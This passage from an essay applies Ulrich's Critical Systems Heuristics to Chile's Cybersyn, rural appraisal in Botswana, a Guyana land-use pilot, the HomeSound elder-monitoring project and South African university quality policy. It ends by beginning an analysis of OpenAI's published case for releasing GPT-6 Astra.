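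Ulrich's argument doesn't fully support that last phrase. He gives good reason to think that the design gave workers no way to choose the purpose of their work, but most factories don't either, and failing to add a freedom is not the same as suppressing one. His analysis is more useful than his label, and more exact than what other critics were writing. John Adams called the model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" in 1973, but his reply to Beer supports Ulrich. Beer had told an audience that liberty must be "a computable function of effectiveness" for any system "whose objectives are known". Adams replied that this is a problem if people dispute the objectives, and in Chile they were disputing them in the streets.

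### Purpose, measure and the part of the workers

The 1981 paper came out two years before the book that contains the twelve questions, but its objections correspond closely to several of them. Medina's history provides evidence for judging how sound those objections are.

Question 2 concerns purpose. The stated aims were socialism and participation, but the network mostly carried output figures. The older checklist defines purpose by consequences, and the network's largest known effect was to help the government survive a strike. By that test, keeping Allende in office was also one of the system's purposes, which Ulrich's phrase about production leaves out, and the striking drivers were among the people the system worked against.

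The measure of improvement (question 3) was whether production variables stayed within their normal ranges. This was narrow even for an economic system, since a mill could have stayed within every range while inflation reduced the value of its workers' wages. Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her 2011 book, lists runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices and black-market hoarding among the problems that Flores came to think the system could not address.

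Question 4, in its older wording, is about who can change that measure. The engineers, who worked for CORFO and other state bodies, selected the variables, the ranges and the recovery times. Workers could affect the figures but had no established way to replace them. At the mill with 60 absent workers, the figure is 15 per cent whether the workers have influenza or object to a new foreman, and in both cases the system treats the absence as a deviation that a manager must correct. The workers might think the foreman is the problem to correct. To act on their view, the managers would need a different variable or a conversation, but the design provided only for the variable the engineers had chosen.

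Beer did want workers to have a larger role. The engineers had instructions to build the factory models with workers' committees, and there were plans for simple operations rooms in the factories, with blackboards instead of screens. After the strike, Beer insisted that workers should control how the system was used and design the models themselves, because there was "no-one better qualified to model a plant". Giving workers this role would have changed the answers to questions 7 and 8, on who counts as an expert and what counts as relevant knowledge. It might also have changed the answer to question 4, if the workers had been free to decide what their models measured.

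Little of this happened. Medina found that engineers often condescended to the workers, or ignored them and dealt with management. The training programmes ended before they could have much effect, and most workers never knew that the system existed. An interventor at an electrical appliance manufacturer did report that production charts motivated his employees, who used them as a basis for bonuses and for rewarding collective output over individual output. The workers benefited from this and may well have welcomed it, but they were still working towards a target that somebody else had set.

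The firms also seem to have lacked the autonomy they were promised. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office processed the firms' figures each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. If his memory is right, senior officials could see a problem before the firm had been given its time to solve it. Beer's claim to have balanced freedom against central power rested on firms having that time before officials were told.

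Medina adds a boundary judgement that is not in the passages Thomas quotes from Ulrich. The designers of the Opsroom replaced the keyboard with large buttons because the men who would sit there could not type, and Beer spoke of eliminating "the girl between themselves and the machinery". He intended the buttons to let workers' committees use the room. Typists were workers too, but Medina observes that the design reflected a definition of "worker" that covered only people employed in factories.

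Beer's proposals for the wider public raise the same difficulty as the factory figures. He wanted to put meters in a sample of Chilean homes so that viewers could signal pleasure or displeasure during a televised political speech. He believed the government could then respond quickly to public demands instead of repressing opposition. Question 11 is about the chance to reject the premises of those in charge. A meter offers a little of that chance because a viewer can turn it down to show displeasure, but she cannot use it to say which premise she rejects or to propose another subject.

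Most of these gaps remain even if one rejects Ulrich's idea of what a factory should be. Allende and Beer had given their own "ought" answers, that workers should take part in management and firms should govern themselves, and the project fell short of them. A reader who thinks Ulrich asks too much of an information system can therefore still accept much of his criticism.

### What Beer's side can answer

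Beer's own explanation was that people had accepted the tools and left out the rest. He had warned that the parts of his invention could become "instruments of oppression" if anyone used them separately. He said that opposition parties wrote to congratulate him on the design, except for its emphasis on workers, and that the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build comparable systems. One member of the Chilean team complained that managers accepted the work only as a means to "a more effective traditional management".

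These facts support Beer's warning, but they also support Ulrich. If a military government could want nearly the same system, then the system did not require participation, even though the Chilean planners hoped to add it. This would not have troubled Beer in principle, because he held that cybernetics is a neutral science that should serve an ideology without developing its own. Ulrich disagreed. Elstob reports that Ulrich thought professionals could never excuse themselves by saying that they only supply tools and that others are responsible for how those tools are used.

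Medina's history is the best evidence of what the designers intended, and it qualifies Ulrich's verdict. The written plans included the workers, so Ulrich's phrase "mere tool design" describes the practice better than the intention. Medina also points out that nobody can say what the finished system would have done. The military coup of 11 September 1973, in which Allende died, came only 22 months after Beer arrived. But her conclusion about those months is close to Ulrich's. She finds that the new technologies helped entrench management practices that had disempowered workers before Allende took office.

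Thomas replies most directly to Ulrich, arguing that the critics use too simple an idea of freedom. Borrowing from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, he says a person's freedom can depend on three things: how far obstacles prevent her from doing what she wants, how wide her range of options is, and who or what sets the limits of that range. Ulrich's complaint is about who sets the limits. Thomas says that Ulrich neglects the range itself, which was very narrow for many Chileans. The parties behind Allende estimated that half a million families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. More efficient production could provide those families with food and housing.

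This is a strong answer to the word "one-sided" because it brings in beneficiaries outside the factory, whom Ulrich's focus on the workplace makes easy to forget. But it does not show that workers had any say over the purpose. A planner who cares about hungry children could still let a mill's employees help decide how to measure the mill's success.

Thomas responds to the question of who fixes the limits by arguing that the viable system model is value-free and cannot be responsible for its uses, so one must judge the government instead. He applies Karl Popper's test, under which a state is free if its citizens can change the government without bloodshed, and concludes that Allende's leadership was not hostile to democracy. On this view, Chilean voters were the source of the system's purpose. That is a better answer to question 4 than Ulrich's language of fascism suggests, although a national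 vote gives the workers in one mill very little influence over the figures CORFO uses to judge them. The answer also depends on the government of the day, which could offer no protection once the army had overthrown it, and the officers who took power would have inherited the network if the team had finished it.

Thomas's defence also weakens Beer's position. Thomas grants that it is hard to imagine an observation that could refute the model when applied to a social organisation, because such organisations depend on so many conditions. Beer relied on the model's scientific standing as assurance that the reforms would work, which makes that standing a guarantor in the sense of question 9. If no result in Chile could have counted against the model, its scientific standing gave Allende's government little reason to expect Chilean industry to be fully effective within a year.

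## Field projects in Botswana and Guyana

Ulrich published his critique of Cybersyn eight years after the project ended, too late for the team to act on it. Martin Reynolds, later his co-author, tried the twelve questions on projects that were still running. *'Unfolding' Natural Resource-Use Information Systems* (Reynolds, 1998) reports on his evaluation of three rural planning projects in Botswana, where he used the questions mostly by himself. In a later project in Guyana, he and Ulrich tried to give the questions to people affected by plans that others had made.

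### Three planning projects in Botswana

Botswana grew rich on diamonds, and its economy grew faster than any other developing country's between independence in 1966 and the late 1980s, but it had one of the worst records for sharing its wealth. More than two thirds of the population lived in the countryside, much of it too dry for profitable farming. Government departments, foreign donors and consultants spent a great deal on natural resource-use appraisal, the study of how people use land, water and wildlife, so that planners could manage these resources better. Reynolds, then a doctoral student at Manchester, wanted to know why it had done so little for the rural poor.

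In the 1990s the favoured remedy was participatory rural appraisal, which the development researcher Robert Chambers had made popular. Facilitators ask villagers to draw maps and diagrams of their area and discuss them, so that planners depend less on surveys. Some researchers already had doubts. David Mosse, who had studied such exercises in western India, described cases where the local elite took them over. Sarah White argued that giving a voice to people who had none should cause some conflict, so observers should be suspicious when there is none. Reynolds thought most critics still concentrated on method, especially on how many people took part, and paid too little attention to what the institutions running the appraisals wanted from them.

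He could have given the twelve questions to villagers as one more technique for their discussions. Instead, he used them to evaluate three projects from outside:

- The Participatory Rural Appraisal Pilot Project trained extension officers, the government staff who advise rural communities, to run appraisals in villages.
- The Natural Resource Management Project supported community schemes for managing natural resources and tried to get ministries to work together.
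- The Botswana Range Inventory and Monitoring Project, in the Ministry of Agriculture, collected information about grazing land for policy advisers.

In Ulrich and Reynolds's account, Reynolds first drew an ideal map, based mainly on background reading and some earlier experience of the country. He then worked out which institutions held which roles, interviewed 78 people connected with the projects, and drew an actual map of each project to compare with the ideal one. He began each interview by asking about the person's role, main concerns and difficulties, then asked about their relations with others. What he learnt about one project often led him to revise his view of the other two.

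Reynolds did the fieldwork in two periods of about five months each, in 1996 and early 1997. He sent interim reports to the people he had interviewed and invited comments in their own words, since they did not know the vocabulary of CSH. Each report opened with his view of the issues and an explanation of his role. At the end, he presented his criticisms to more than 50 people from the three projects at a seminar at the University of Botswana.

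### The ideal map and the institutions

The table compares some of the answers in the ideal map with what Reynolds found.

| Question | Reynolds's ideal | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficiary | The rural poor, future generations and non-human nature | Government departments, as immediate beneficiaries |
| 3. Measure of improvement | Less rural poverty, and natural resources in better condition | Participation and self-help projects (appraisal pilot); number of community schemes (resource management); economic measures such as agricultural output (range monitoring) |
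| 4. Decision-maker | People who use communal land | Donor agencies |
| 7. Expert | People who use communal land, with advice from scientists and others | Academic and commercial consultants |
| 10. Witness | Citizens collectively | Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) |

All three projects were meant to help the rural poor, but the immediate benefit went to government departments, which could take part in better appraisals and so design better policies on behalf of rural people. This need not be a fault, because a ministry that plans better may well do more for the poor, but somebody has to make sure that it does. Reynolds worked on the assumption that officials would represent the rural poor and that NGOs would step in if they failed, and he recorded this in his fieldwork notes so that he could keep checking it.

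Reynolds's own findings cast doubt on the second half of the assumption. The NGOs said they spoke for the poor and for future generations, but they answered mainly to the government and to donors. This affects the evaluation as well as the projects. Reynolds watched villagers take part in an appraisal, but his interviews were with representatives of government departments, donor agencies, consultancies and NGOs. His understanding of what the poor needed therefore came largely from institutions that, by his own account, represented them badly.

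The answer to question 4, which asks who the decision-maker is, depends on the wording. Under the newer wording, donors were the decision-makers because they supplied money and other conditions of success. Under the older wording, the decision-maker would be whoever could replace a count of participants with a measure of poverty. That might have been a donor, a ministry or a project manager, and a critic of the count would need to persuade them.

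The ideal map also has an unexpected answer on legitimacy. Reynolds listed private landowners and the diamond industry among those who might suffer from the ideal system, and who should therefore be able to challenge it, because they compete for communal resources. He had already made the users of communal land the decision-makers and main experts, and the rural poor the beneficiaries. The people left outside were fairly rich, so the witness who speaks for them is not always an advocate for the weak.

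### Where the ideal came from

Ulrich and Reynolds present the ideal map as the evaluator's personal starting point. In his 1998 article, Reynolds says he derived his ideal of appraisal from four national ideals that people in Botswana often invoked: democracy, development, self-reliance and unity. For his report on the pilot's village exercise, he used a third standard, the objectives in the pilot's terms of reference.

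Some of these standards are easier to reject than others. An official who thinks ministries should control communal land can reject Reynolds's personal ideal. The country's stated ideals are harder to reject, but they are so broad that a supporter of fencing could appeal to "development" as easily as an opponent could. The pilot's own objectives are the hardest to dismiss, but an evaluator who uses only those cannot ask whether they were the right ones.

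The two accounts also differ about the interviews. Ulrich and Reynolds say that Reynolds designed them around the CSH questions, but the 1998 article describes a first round based on the soft systems methodology checklist of clients, actors, transformation, worldview, owners and environment. Reynolds notes that Ulrich went beyond that methodology by adding categories for people who are affected but not involved. Reynolds's criticisms on legitimacy may therefore come more from his later analysis than from his questions in the first interviews.

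### The appraisal pilot under the four headings

The pilot shows most clearly how the answers depend on one another. Under motivation, Ulrich and Reynolds report that the immediate beneficiaries were the extension officers, who learnt how to facilitate meetings. The main measures of success were how many people participated and how many self-help projects followed. Suppose people from 60 of a village's 100 households come to an appraisal and start three vegetable gardens, while a landowner fences off the pasture where they kept their goats. By the pilot's measures this would be a success, even if the village ended the year poorer. Reynolds suggested that the rural poor might gain more from better access to resources and more control over them.

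On the issue of control, he looked at what was happening to the land. The government was encouraging people to privatise and fence communal land and cutting its help for local development projects, so poor villagers depended more and more on contracts with landowners and on donor-supported collective projects. An extension officer could do nothing about the fences, so for the pilot's staff they belonged to the decision environment. But the government that ran the pilot could have changed its land policy, so the fences were not beyond everyone's control.

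The pilot's guarantor, under the heading of knowledge, was participation. Its staff assumed that poverty would fall if more of the poor took part. Reynolds asked whether this assumption distracted them from a large body of evidence linking rural poverty with the fencing policy that began in the mid-1970s. Ulrich and Reynolds give no figures for this link, and a correlation alone would not show that fences made people poor. But it would still give an anti-poverty project good reason to look at land, which the pilot did not do.

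Reynolds's findings on legitimacy help to explain why. Many of the people he interviewed believed that generous government handouts, especially drought relief, had made rural people passive. They called for the government to step back and allow "development from within". Attendance at meetings is a sensible measure of improvement if the problem is passivity, but a poor one if the problem is that villagers have lost their land. The worldview (question 12) had therefore determined the measure (question 3) before the pilot collected any data.

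Reynolds also saw an appraisal in practice during a seven-day exercise in a village. Each morning the facilitators showed the villagers large sheets summarising the previous day's discussion, and the villagers corrected them. Reynolds found these exchanges some of the liveliest and most constructive moments of the week. But when the facilitators met afterwards, they seemed more concerned about having to change their carefully made sheets than about what the villagers had said. Counting the participants would not have shown whether the facilitators listened to them.

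Rural people had a similarly limited role in the other two projects. The Natural Resource Management Project treated community schemes mainly as evidence that ministries were cooperating, and Reynolds asked whether the schemes reached the very poor. In the range monitoring project, villagers could use their local knowledge to check and correct remote sensing data, but they had no say in what the data were for.

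Reynolds phrased many of these criticisms as questions, such as whether more participation was likely to reduce poverty at all. The criticisms show that the projects failed to consider something, but not how much poorer or richer anyone became as a result. Ulrich and Reynolds also acknowledge that their published summaries look very negative and omit the projects' creative aspects, which Reynolds had described in his reports to the staff.

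### An objection from one of the interviewees

One interviewee objected strongly to the seminar paper. This person had promoted participatory appraisal in Botswana for seven years and worked on a project with $22 million from USAID, the American aid agency. In January 1997 the interviewee wrote to Reynolds that without a sampling strategy the paper was only his personal opinion and was not fit for public presentation. Five days later the interviewee wrote to the director of Reynolds's institute in Manchester, complaining that Reynolds lacked the courage to test his hypothesis in "the cold waters of objective analysis".

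Reynolds replied in his article that sampling and hypothesis testing are useful where an investigator can control the relevant factors, but that other kinds of inquiry depend more on communication and dialogue. He quoted the sociologist J. F. Galliher, who observed that people can dismiss research as unscientific when their real reasons are political. Reynolds had expected the paper to cause discomfort and had given project managers time to respond before the seminar.

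Both had a point. No sample could settle whether appraisal ought to serve ministries or the rural poor, so the interviewee was wrong to treat the lack of one as a reason to keep the whole paper from the public. But Reynolds also made factual claims, for example that the belief in rural passivity was widespread, and readers can't judge that claim without knowing how he chose the people he spoke to. The interviewee may well have been defending a large budget, but that doesn't affect whether 78 interviews gave a fair picture.

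The interim reports drew many comments, and the seminar let staff from different projects argue with Reynolds and one another. Ulrich and Reynolds do not report that any of the three projects changed what it measured.

### Giving the questions to people in Guyana

The North Rupununi, in south-west Guyana, is home to the Makushi, an Amerindian people. Its wetlands and forests are among the world's most diverse in plant and animal species. The government and international companies wanted more of its timber, gold and fish. Many land-use projects affected the Makushi without involving them, which put them in the position that questions 10 to 12 describe.

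ECOSENSUS (Electronic/Ecological Collaborative Sensemaking Support System) was an 18-month pilot project with British research funding. It mainly aimed to develop software to help people in remote areas discuss environmental decisions with planners and scientists elsewhere. The team linked a mapping program with one that displays a discussion as a diagram of questions, answers and arguments. Ulrich and Reynolds wanted to build the twelve questions into the diagram program, so that people using a land-use map could also discuss whose concerns it reflected.

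The questions had to be reworded to fit on the screen and to make sense to people more used to speech and pictures than to written documents. Ulrich and Reynolds wrote a template for each of the four uses of the questions and ranked them by difficulty. The template for ideal mapping turned question 1 into "Whom do we want to serve?", with prompts about primary clients, secondary clients and people the group would like to serve but realistically could not. The prompts for question 4 covered people who could stop the group and people who could redefine its measure of improvement, which brought back the older meaning of that question. The template for the challenge, the most difficult use, suggested ways to counter someone's answer, such as voicing a doubt or asking what would follow if one redefined expertise.

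The ideal-mapping template is clearly worded, but it is written for people who are making a plan. One of its questions, for example, is what "we" want to do to emancipate others from "our premises and promises". That suits a village planning its own use of the wetlands. A Makushi fisherman worried about a company's plan would first have to reword the question to ask what the company will do to free him from its premises and promises.

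In a first field test, participants' understanding of the questions varied considerably. They understood and appreciated the questions more when the team tied them to one of the four purposes. This makes sense, because "Who is the decision-maker?" is puzzling until one knows whether the aim is to describe a hope or to contest a plan. The evidence is thin, though, because Ulrich and Reynolds report no scores, and participants who had already seen the questions might have understood them better the second time anyway.

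### What the eighteen respondents said

The team asked 18 people to use the questions to express their concerns about land-use plans for the wetlands. English was a second language for most of the participants. Ulrich and Reynolds print a selection of the answers without saying who gave them.

The respondents disagreed about the beneficiary. One wanted different levels of client, based on how much people depended on the Rupununi, so that a villager could use its resources to earn money and send his children to school. Another thought the researchers should be the client, since they supplied information to local communities and the world. A third chose national institutions, because they needed information for their decisions. On control, one respondent said that project managers and, to some extent, field researchers currently made the decisions, and mentioned that nobody was collecting water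 quality data because the testing kit had broken. Another thought the North Rupununi District Development Board should decide.

Some of these people may have been talking about different systems. Those who named researchers as clients or mentioned a broken water kit seem to have been thinking of a scientific project in the wetlands, whereas the villager with school fees to pay fits a plan for using the land. If so, they disagreed about beneficiaries partly because they understood the question differently. CSH is supposed to reveal such misunderstandings, and a facilitator could have done so here by asking each person which plan they had in mind.

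Relatively few people answered the questions on legitimacy. Ulrich and Reynolds say they expected this, because in Amerindian culture legitimacy rests with the village elders and people do not easily raise the subject. If so, "with our elders" would have been a good reply to question 11, which the older checklist defines partly by asking where legitimacy lies. Perhaps the respondents found the wording obscure, or perhaps they did not want to discuss their elders' authority with outsiders, but we cannot tell which from the number of missing answers.

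Of those who did answer, one observed that people may support a project even though their vision differs from that of the people who conceived it, a point close to the centre of Ulrich's method. Others offered general statements such as "Sustainable development is possible", which do not identify whose view prevails or who loses by it.

The project also began an online course on managing natural resources as a team, for NGO representatives of the Amerindian community and students at the University of Guyana. It ended before the course was complete, though the team published some of the material. Looking back, Ulrich and Reynolds listed the project's limits under the four headings of their own method:

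- Motivation: the team had to produce electronic tools for its sponsor and did not begin by exploring what the intended users needed.
- Control: the team had underestimated how much time, staff, local facilitation and internet access the dialogue would require.
- Knowledge: there was little experience of using such software with marginalised groups, and it was hard to record conversations in a form that everyone could follow.
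- Legitimacy: some participants found the subject difficult, and the authors had few chances to find out how the project affected third parties.

The first of these is a frank admission of the same gap that Reynolds had criticised in Botswana. The project was for the Makushi, but the sponsor's objectives came first. On the last point, the paper's example of likely "victims" is conventional environmental planners. The example could equally have been Makushi families who took no part and whose land the participants were discussing.

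Ulrich and Reynolds still think the questions made a difference. In their view, the project gradually moved from technical matters to the concerns behind the land-use maps, although the Amerindian participants were less involved than the two had hoped. They also came to doubt that software was the best way to teach the method at this stage. In 2010 they had described CSH as one of the project's computer-assisted tools, but by 2020 they recommended learning it mainly through study, practice and conversation.

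### A villager's question about new crops

Ulrich wrote his short introduction to CSH for the ECOSENSUS website, and it includes an imaginary plan for new crops in the North Rupununi. He suggests two challenges the villager could raise. The first, about who has the means and skills to adopt the new method, is question 1 restated as a doubt.

If the planners reply that every family can take part because the government will supply seed and training, they have made a promise that the village can check after the first season. If they reply that a family needs its own pump, everybody at the meeting knows that the plan is for families with pumps. Either way, the villager has learnt something about who the plan will benefit.

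Her second challenge concerns worldview. The planners say that local people will benefit from a new way to make a living, but she wonders whether people will want it or will feel that it is not part of their cultural heritage. She could be wrong, and some of her neighbours may be eager to try it. The planners can find out only by asking them, and until they do, their claim of a benefit is based on a guess about what the villagers value.

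Ulrich expects such questions to put villagers and planners on an equal footing, but the example depends on a villager who can speak at the meeting, is willing to question specialists in public, and has listeners who can press them to answer. Without those listeners, a planner could ignore her without consequence. The field test also gives some reason for caution, because few respondents took up the questions on legitimacy, the group that includes her second challenge.

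### An expert's use and shared use

Ulrich and Reynolds describe the Botswana study as a largely "expert-driven" use of the questions. It produced much more than the work in Guyana: a complete ideal map, an actual map of each of three projects, and criticisms specific enough for the staff to dispute. One person who knew the method could consider all twelve answers together and notice, for instance, that a belief that villagers were passive had led to a count of participants. But although Reynolds recorded the ideals of the people he interviewed, he judged the projects against his own ideal map, and the villagers whose poverty mattered most to him did not help to draw it.

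In Guyana the participants gave their own "ought" answers. These were fragmentary and sometimes hard to interpret, and getting them took facilitators, translation and more time than the project had. Sharing the questions with participants did not remove the experts' influence, because Ulrich and Reynolds chose the questions, wrote the prompts and decided which answers to print. Still, the claim that the local communities ought to count as professionals came from a respondent, not from an evaluator guessing what participants would want.

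The two approaches can support each other. People affected by a plan can best say what they want from it, while an evaluator with time and access to documents can more easily establish how it works. Reynolds partly combined the approaches in Botswana by asking for comments on his drafts, though he asked mainly the staff of institutions. If villagers had drawn the ideal map, the interviewee with the $22 million project could not have dismissed it as one student's opinion, but could still have asked how Reynolds chose the villagers.

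Neither approach gives anyone the power to act on the answers, and Ulrich leaves such decisions to democratic institutions. Participants in the Botswana seminar could discuss land policy but not change it. In Guyana, one respondent named a board that ought to make the decisions, but the project had no authority to give the board that role.

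## A software project and a university quality policy

Two other users of the twelve questions were closer to a decision than anyone in the Botswana and Guyana projects. One was an engineer writing the requirements for a device, and the other was a researcher whose findings reached the agency drafting a policy.

### Microphones in the homes of elderly people

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which a team works out what a system must do, whom to ask about it and how to tell whether it succeeds. *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* (Duboc, McCord and colleagues, 2019) combines it with CSH in HomeSound, a Spanish project for frail elderly people living at home. The developers wanted to install networked microphones and write software to pick out unusual sounds, which might reveal an accident or the kind of change in routine that can accompany the start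 of dementia.

The requirements engineer knew the developers but had never used CSH. Two researchers in Toronto who knew the method helped her draw up six versions of an ideal map. After each version, the three of them discussed what was missing and whom to consult next.

| Map | New source | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer's memory of talks with developers, non-profit organisations, families and carers | Beneficiary: elderly people. Purpose: greater independence. Measures: independence, well-being and years living alone at home |
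| 2 | Notes from those talks and earlier interviews | Families join the primary beneficiaries; society and the health system become secondary ones |
| 3 | A social worker and a psychologist | New measures, including social support and carers' anxiety; more decision-makers |
| 4 | A philosopher specialising in technology, ethics and privacy | Autonomy becomes a primary aim; the general public becomes a desired source of expertise |
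| 5 | An IT security specialist | Risks of microphones in the home; repeated security audits |
| 6 | Translation into a standard requirements document | Two social aims reclassified as unrealistic |

The questions about success had the most visible effect. In the first map, the guarantor was a fall in the number of distressed calls that elderly people made to their carers. After the interviews for the third map, the team called this a false guarantor. A woman who stops ringing her daughter may feel safer, or she may have become too confused to use the phone. The same interviews changed the team's view of the purpose. The device could offer security, but it could not make people more independent because it did nothing for their physical and emotional needs.

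The philosopher then asked whether the device might reduce its users' autonomy, since they ought to be able to decide for themselves when to get help, and whether families might rely on it and give less human contact. Duboc and colleagues write that the developers had not questioned these matters before. Becker, one of the co-authors, explains the gap in a short account, *Critical Systems Thinking and Design*, by distinguishing visible boundaries from invisible ones. A software team normally discusses what is in scope, but seldom who may speak on an issue or what counts as valid knowledge about it.

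For the sixth map, the engineer transferred the answers to Volere, a widely used template for requirements documents. This made the team think about what the device itself could achieve. The team found that it could not achieve two of the aims: helping society by letting people stay at home longer, and reducing the cost of social security.

The twelve questions helped the team notice whose knowledge it lacked. It looked for the social worker and the psychologist because it had begun to doubt its measures of success, and for the security specialist because the fourth map had shown how little attention it had paid to security. The interviewees also deserve much of the credit, since the questions contain no information about dementia or microphones. Another method might have revealed the same gaps, and there was no second team working without CSH to compare.

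None of the six maps included the views of elderly people themselves, which was a large omission, though the team was starting to collect them when it wrote the article. Until then, families and professionals had spoken for them. Some people with dementia may need a witness to speak for them, but many elderly people can say for themselves whether they want a microphone in the kitchen.

The security specialist had raised an even more basic doubt, that listening to people's homes might be the wrong solution. In the fifth map, this doubt became a list of risks and countermeasures, with the number of vulnerabilities found in audits as a new guarantor. But a low number could mean either a secure device or a careless audit. The team also worried that assessing risks might distract it from asking whether the project was morally justified.

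All the published maps are ideal maps, which Ulrich recommends for the start of a project, but an actual map would have addressed whose interests HomeSound was already serving. The project was exploring "technology transfer", moving a technology from research into use, so it might have been serving the developers, who had an acoustic technology and were looking for applications.

Duboc and colleagues don't say how much time or money the exercise took. They consider CSH quick to adopt without much study of social theory. However, their own engineer had two experienced mentors and interviewed at least four outside specialists, which a commercial team with a tight deadline might not manage. The questions changed the list of stakeholders, the aims and the requirements document, but the article describes the project at too early a stage to show whether the questions also changed the device.

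### Who decides what a good university is?

The education researcher Kathy Luckett applied CSH to a policy that was further along. In 2001 South Africa set up the Higher Education Quality Committee, an agency with legal authority to audit universities' quality systems and accredit their courses. The government wanted it to help undo the effects of apartheid, which had left universities with very unequal standards and black students with high failure and drop-out rates.

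In *The Introduction of External Quality Assurance in South African Higher Education*, Luckett (2007) describes the dispute using a framework based on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and others. She uses it to ask who decides what counts as quality, who sets the criteria and whom the evaluation is for. These questions are close to Ulrich's about the decision-maker, the measure of improvement and the beneficiary. She also sets out the reasoning behind the policy, which was that outside checks would improve management, better management would improve teaching, better teaching would produce more good graduates, and those graduates would develop the economy. In Ulrich's terms, this reasoning was the policy's guarantor, and it could fail at any step. One senior academic manager told Luckett that a good quality management system did not necessarily lead to good education.

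In 2003 and 2004 Luckett sent questionnaires to all 21 universities and interviewed 33 people: 16 managers, 11 academics and 6 officials of the agency. They agreed that universities needed some outside check but disagreed about what kind. The disagreement followed the type of university more closely than the person's job:

- People at historically English-medium universities, which had opposed apartheid and kept a good deal of autonomy, mostly saw the proposals as a threat to academic freedom.
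- People at historically Afrikaans-medium universities, which had a tradition of compliance, were more willing to accept them. One manager predicted, "we're going to hate it, but we'll do it".
- Many people at historically black universities hoped that the state would force weak institutions to improve, or supported its plans for social change.

An interviewee who had worked at a historically black university said that some staff there sold changes to marks and graded scripts without opening them. A powerful agency might protect students at such a university, though a professor elsewhere could reasonably see it as a danger. The interviews did not include students, although the policy's stated aim was to give all students good opportunities to learn.

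Hutcheson and colleagues report in a 2023 review that the findings of Luckett's separate 2006 CSH study influenced the final design of the policy instruments, the means by which the agency would carry out its policy. This is better evidence of an effect than anything from Botswana or Guyana, but they do not specify what changed. In her thesis on the same policy, *The quality assurance of teaching and learning in higher education* (2006), Luckett attributes great improvements in the instruments partly to the agency's own consultation, so it is hard to tell how much CSH contributed. She also records that serious differences remained between the agency and some of the groups it had consulted.

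Luckett was cautious too. According to Hutcheson and colleagues, she thought the coercive setting limited what CSH could do about power and control, and she pointed to the dominant influence of a young democracy on policy. The universities might improve the criteria by arguing about them, but a 1997 law had already given the state authority to impose a system of audits.

### What if nobody has to listen?

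Luckett's doubt is part of an older dispute. In 1984 the systems researchers Michael Jackson and Paul Keys proposed sorting problems by how complex they are and how much the people involved agree, and choosing a method to match. Jackson and others came to see CSH as the method for coercive situations, in which some people can impose their will on the rest. Ulrich rejected this limited role. He thought anyone applying systems methods to society should examine boundary judgements, whether or not the situation looked coercive.

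Gerald Midgley, another systems researcher, objected in 1997 that CSH fails in coercive situations. As Hutcheson and colleagues explain, he defined coercion as the "closure of debate". The twelve questions depend on people being willing to discuss the answers. If those in charge refuse, the method cannot start, and the people affected need political action and campaigning instead. In *Systemic Intervention* (2014), Midgley still asks practitioners to explore boundaries and respond to marginalisation, but he also recommends drawing on a wide range of other methods.

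In a 2003 article that the review quotes, Ulrich answers by defining coercion differently, as "structural conditions that create an asymmetry of discursive chances", meaning that some people have a better chance than others of making their case. On this view, coercion is a matter of degree and exists in nearly every real discussion, and CSH can help by making the chances more equal. A lecturer at a poor university may be unable to match the agency's specialists on methods of evaluation, but she can still ask whose idea of quality the criteria express. Ulrich says he designed the method to strengthen the critical competence of ordinary people as well as researchers and decision-makers.

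The reply is convincing where people can speak but do so on unequal terms. It does not remove Midgley's objection, because even an excellent question may go unanswered. Redefining coercion only shows that many situations fall outside the objection. A single policy can involve both kinds of situation. In South Africa in 2003, the design of the audits was open to argument, but the agency's legal power to conduct them was much less so. A user of CSH would need to ask which decisions are still open before expecting the questions to influence them.

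Even if Midgley's objection holds, people can use the questions to draw an actual map from public documents, compare it with their own ideal map and publish both without the cooperation of those in charge. The result might help a campaign, a court or a parliamentary committee. This requires access to documents and the freedom to publish, so it would be hardest to do where coercion is harshest. Hutcheson and colleagues argue that exposing how power works is a first step even in corrupt or authoritarian settings, but accept that it is uncertain how much CSH can change there.

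The dispute matters in practice because, according to the same review, researchers most often choose CSH for situations involving coercion or unequal power.

### The published record

The review also gives some idea of how widely researchers use CSH. Its search returned 111 documents for CSH, fewer than for soft systems methodology and far fewer than the 2,289 for cognitive mapping, a technique for drawing how people think about a problem. The cognitive mapping figure may be inflated, because psychologists also use the term for the way people and animals remember places. The reviewers kept 77 papers on CSH and list 11 of them as theory and discussion. Education is the largest field of application, with seven papers, followed by agriculture with five.

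Hutcheson and colleagues say that authors emphasise the comparison between "is" and "ought" to different degrees, but they do not count how many studies asked both sets of questions. Their example of strong emphasis is a study of water management in Australia, which identified what had helped community-based policies succeed and what stood in the way of better results. The reviewers use "ideal mapping" to mean comparing the ideal with the existing situation, whereas Ulrich uses it to mean drawing up the ideal alone. A study that reports an ideal map may therefore not have examined the existing situation.

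The review also does not tally outcomes. Twelve of the 77 papers, including the HomeSound study, describe themselves as action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while studying it. In the most striking case, researchers in Colombia spent several years developing a peace education programme with schools and communities affected by violence. They reported that the programme had reached more than a million people, and they credited CSH with helping them question moral assumptions that others took for granted. But they combined CSH with other methods, so that figure cannot measure what CSH achieved. The reviewers conclude that action research demonstrates the benefits of CSH, but the cases they describe show only that CSH can contribute to useful work, not how often it does so or whether another method would have done as well.

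The review, published in 2023, has no separate category for AI and cannot cover later applications. Of its cases described in this section, HomeSound is the closest to AI, because its software was meant to interpret the sounds of a person's daily life. Duboc and colleagues describe a related detector that uses a statistical model to separate unusual noises from the background. Its most mature use was monitoring road traffic noise, where a mistake has very different consequences from missing a fall in someone's home.

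## OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra: who is served

HomeSound's developers cooperated with the people who questioned their plans. Outsiders who want to question an AI company usually have only what it publishes, but OpenAI has published a good deal about GPT-6 Astra. The model can write software, operate a computer and work on long tasks by itself. OpenAI judged it better at attacking other computers than any of its earlier models, and released it on 3 September 2026. The company does not use Ulrich's vocabulary, so matching its statements to his questions takes interpretation, and another reader might match some differently.

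### From a dangerous capability to a release

OpenAI makes its main claim in *Path to Astra* (2026), which came out two days before the model. The company believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework".

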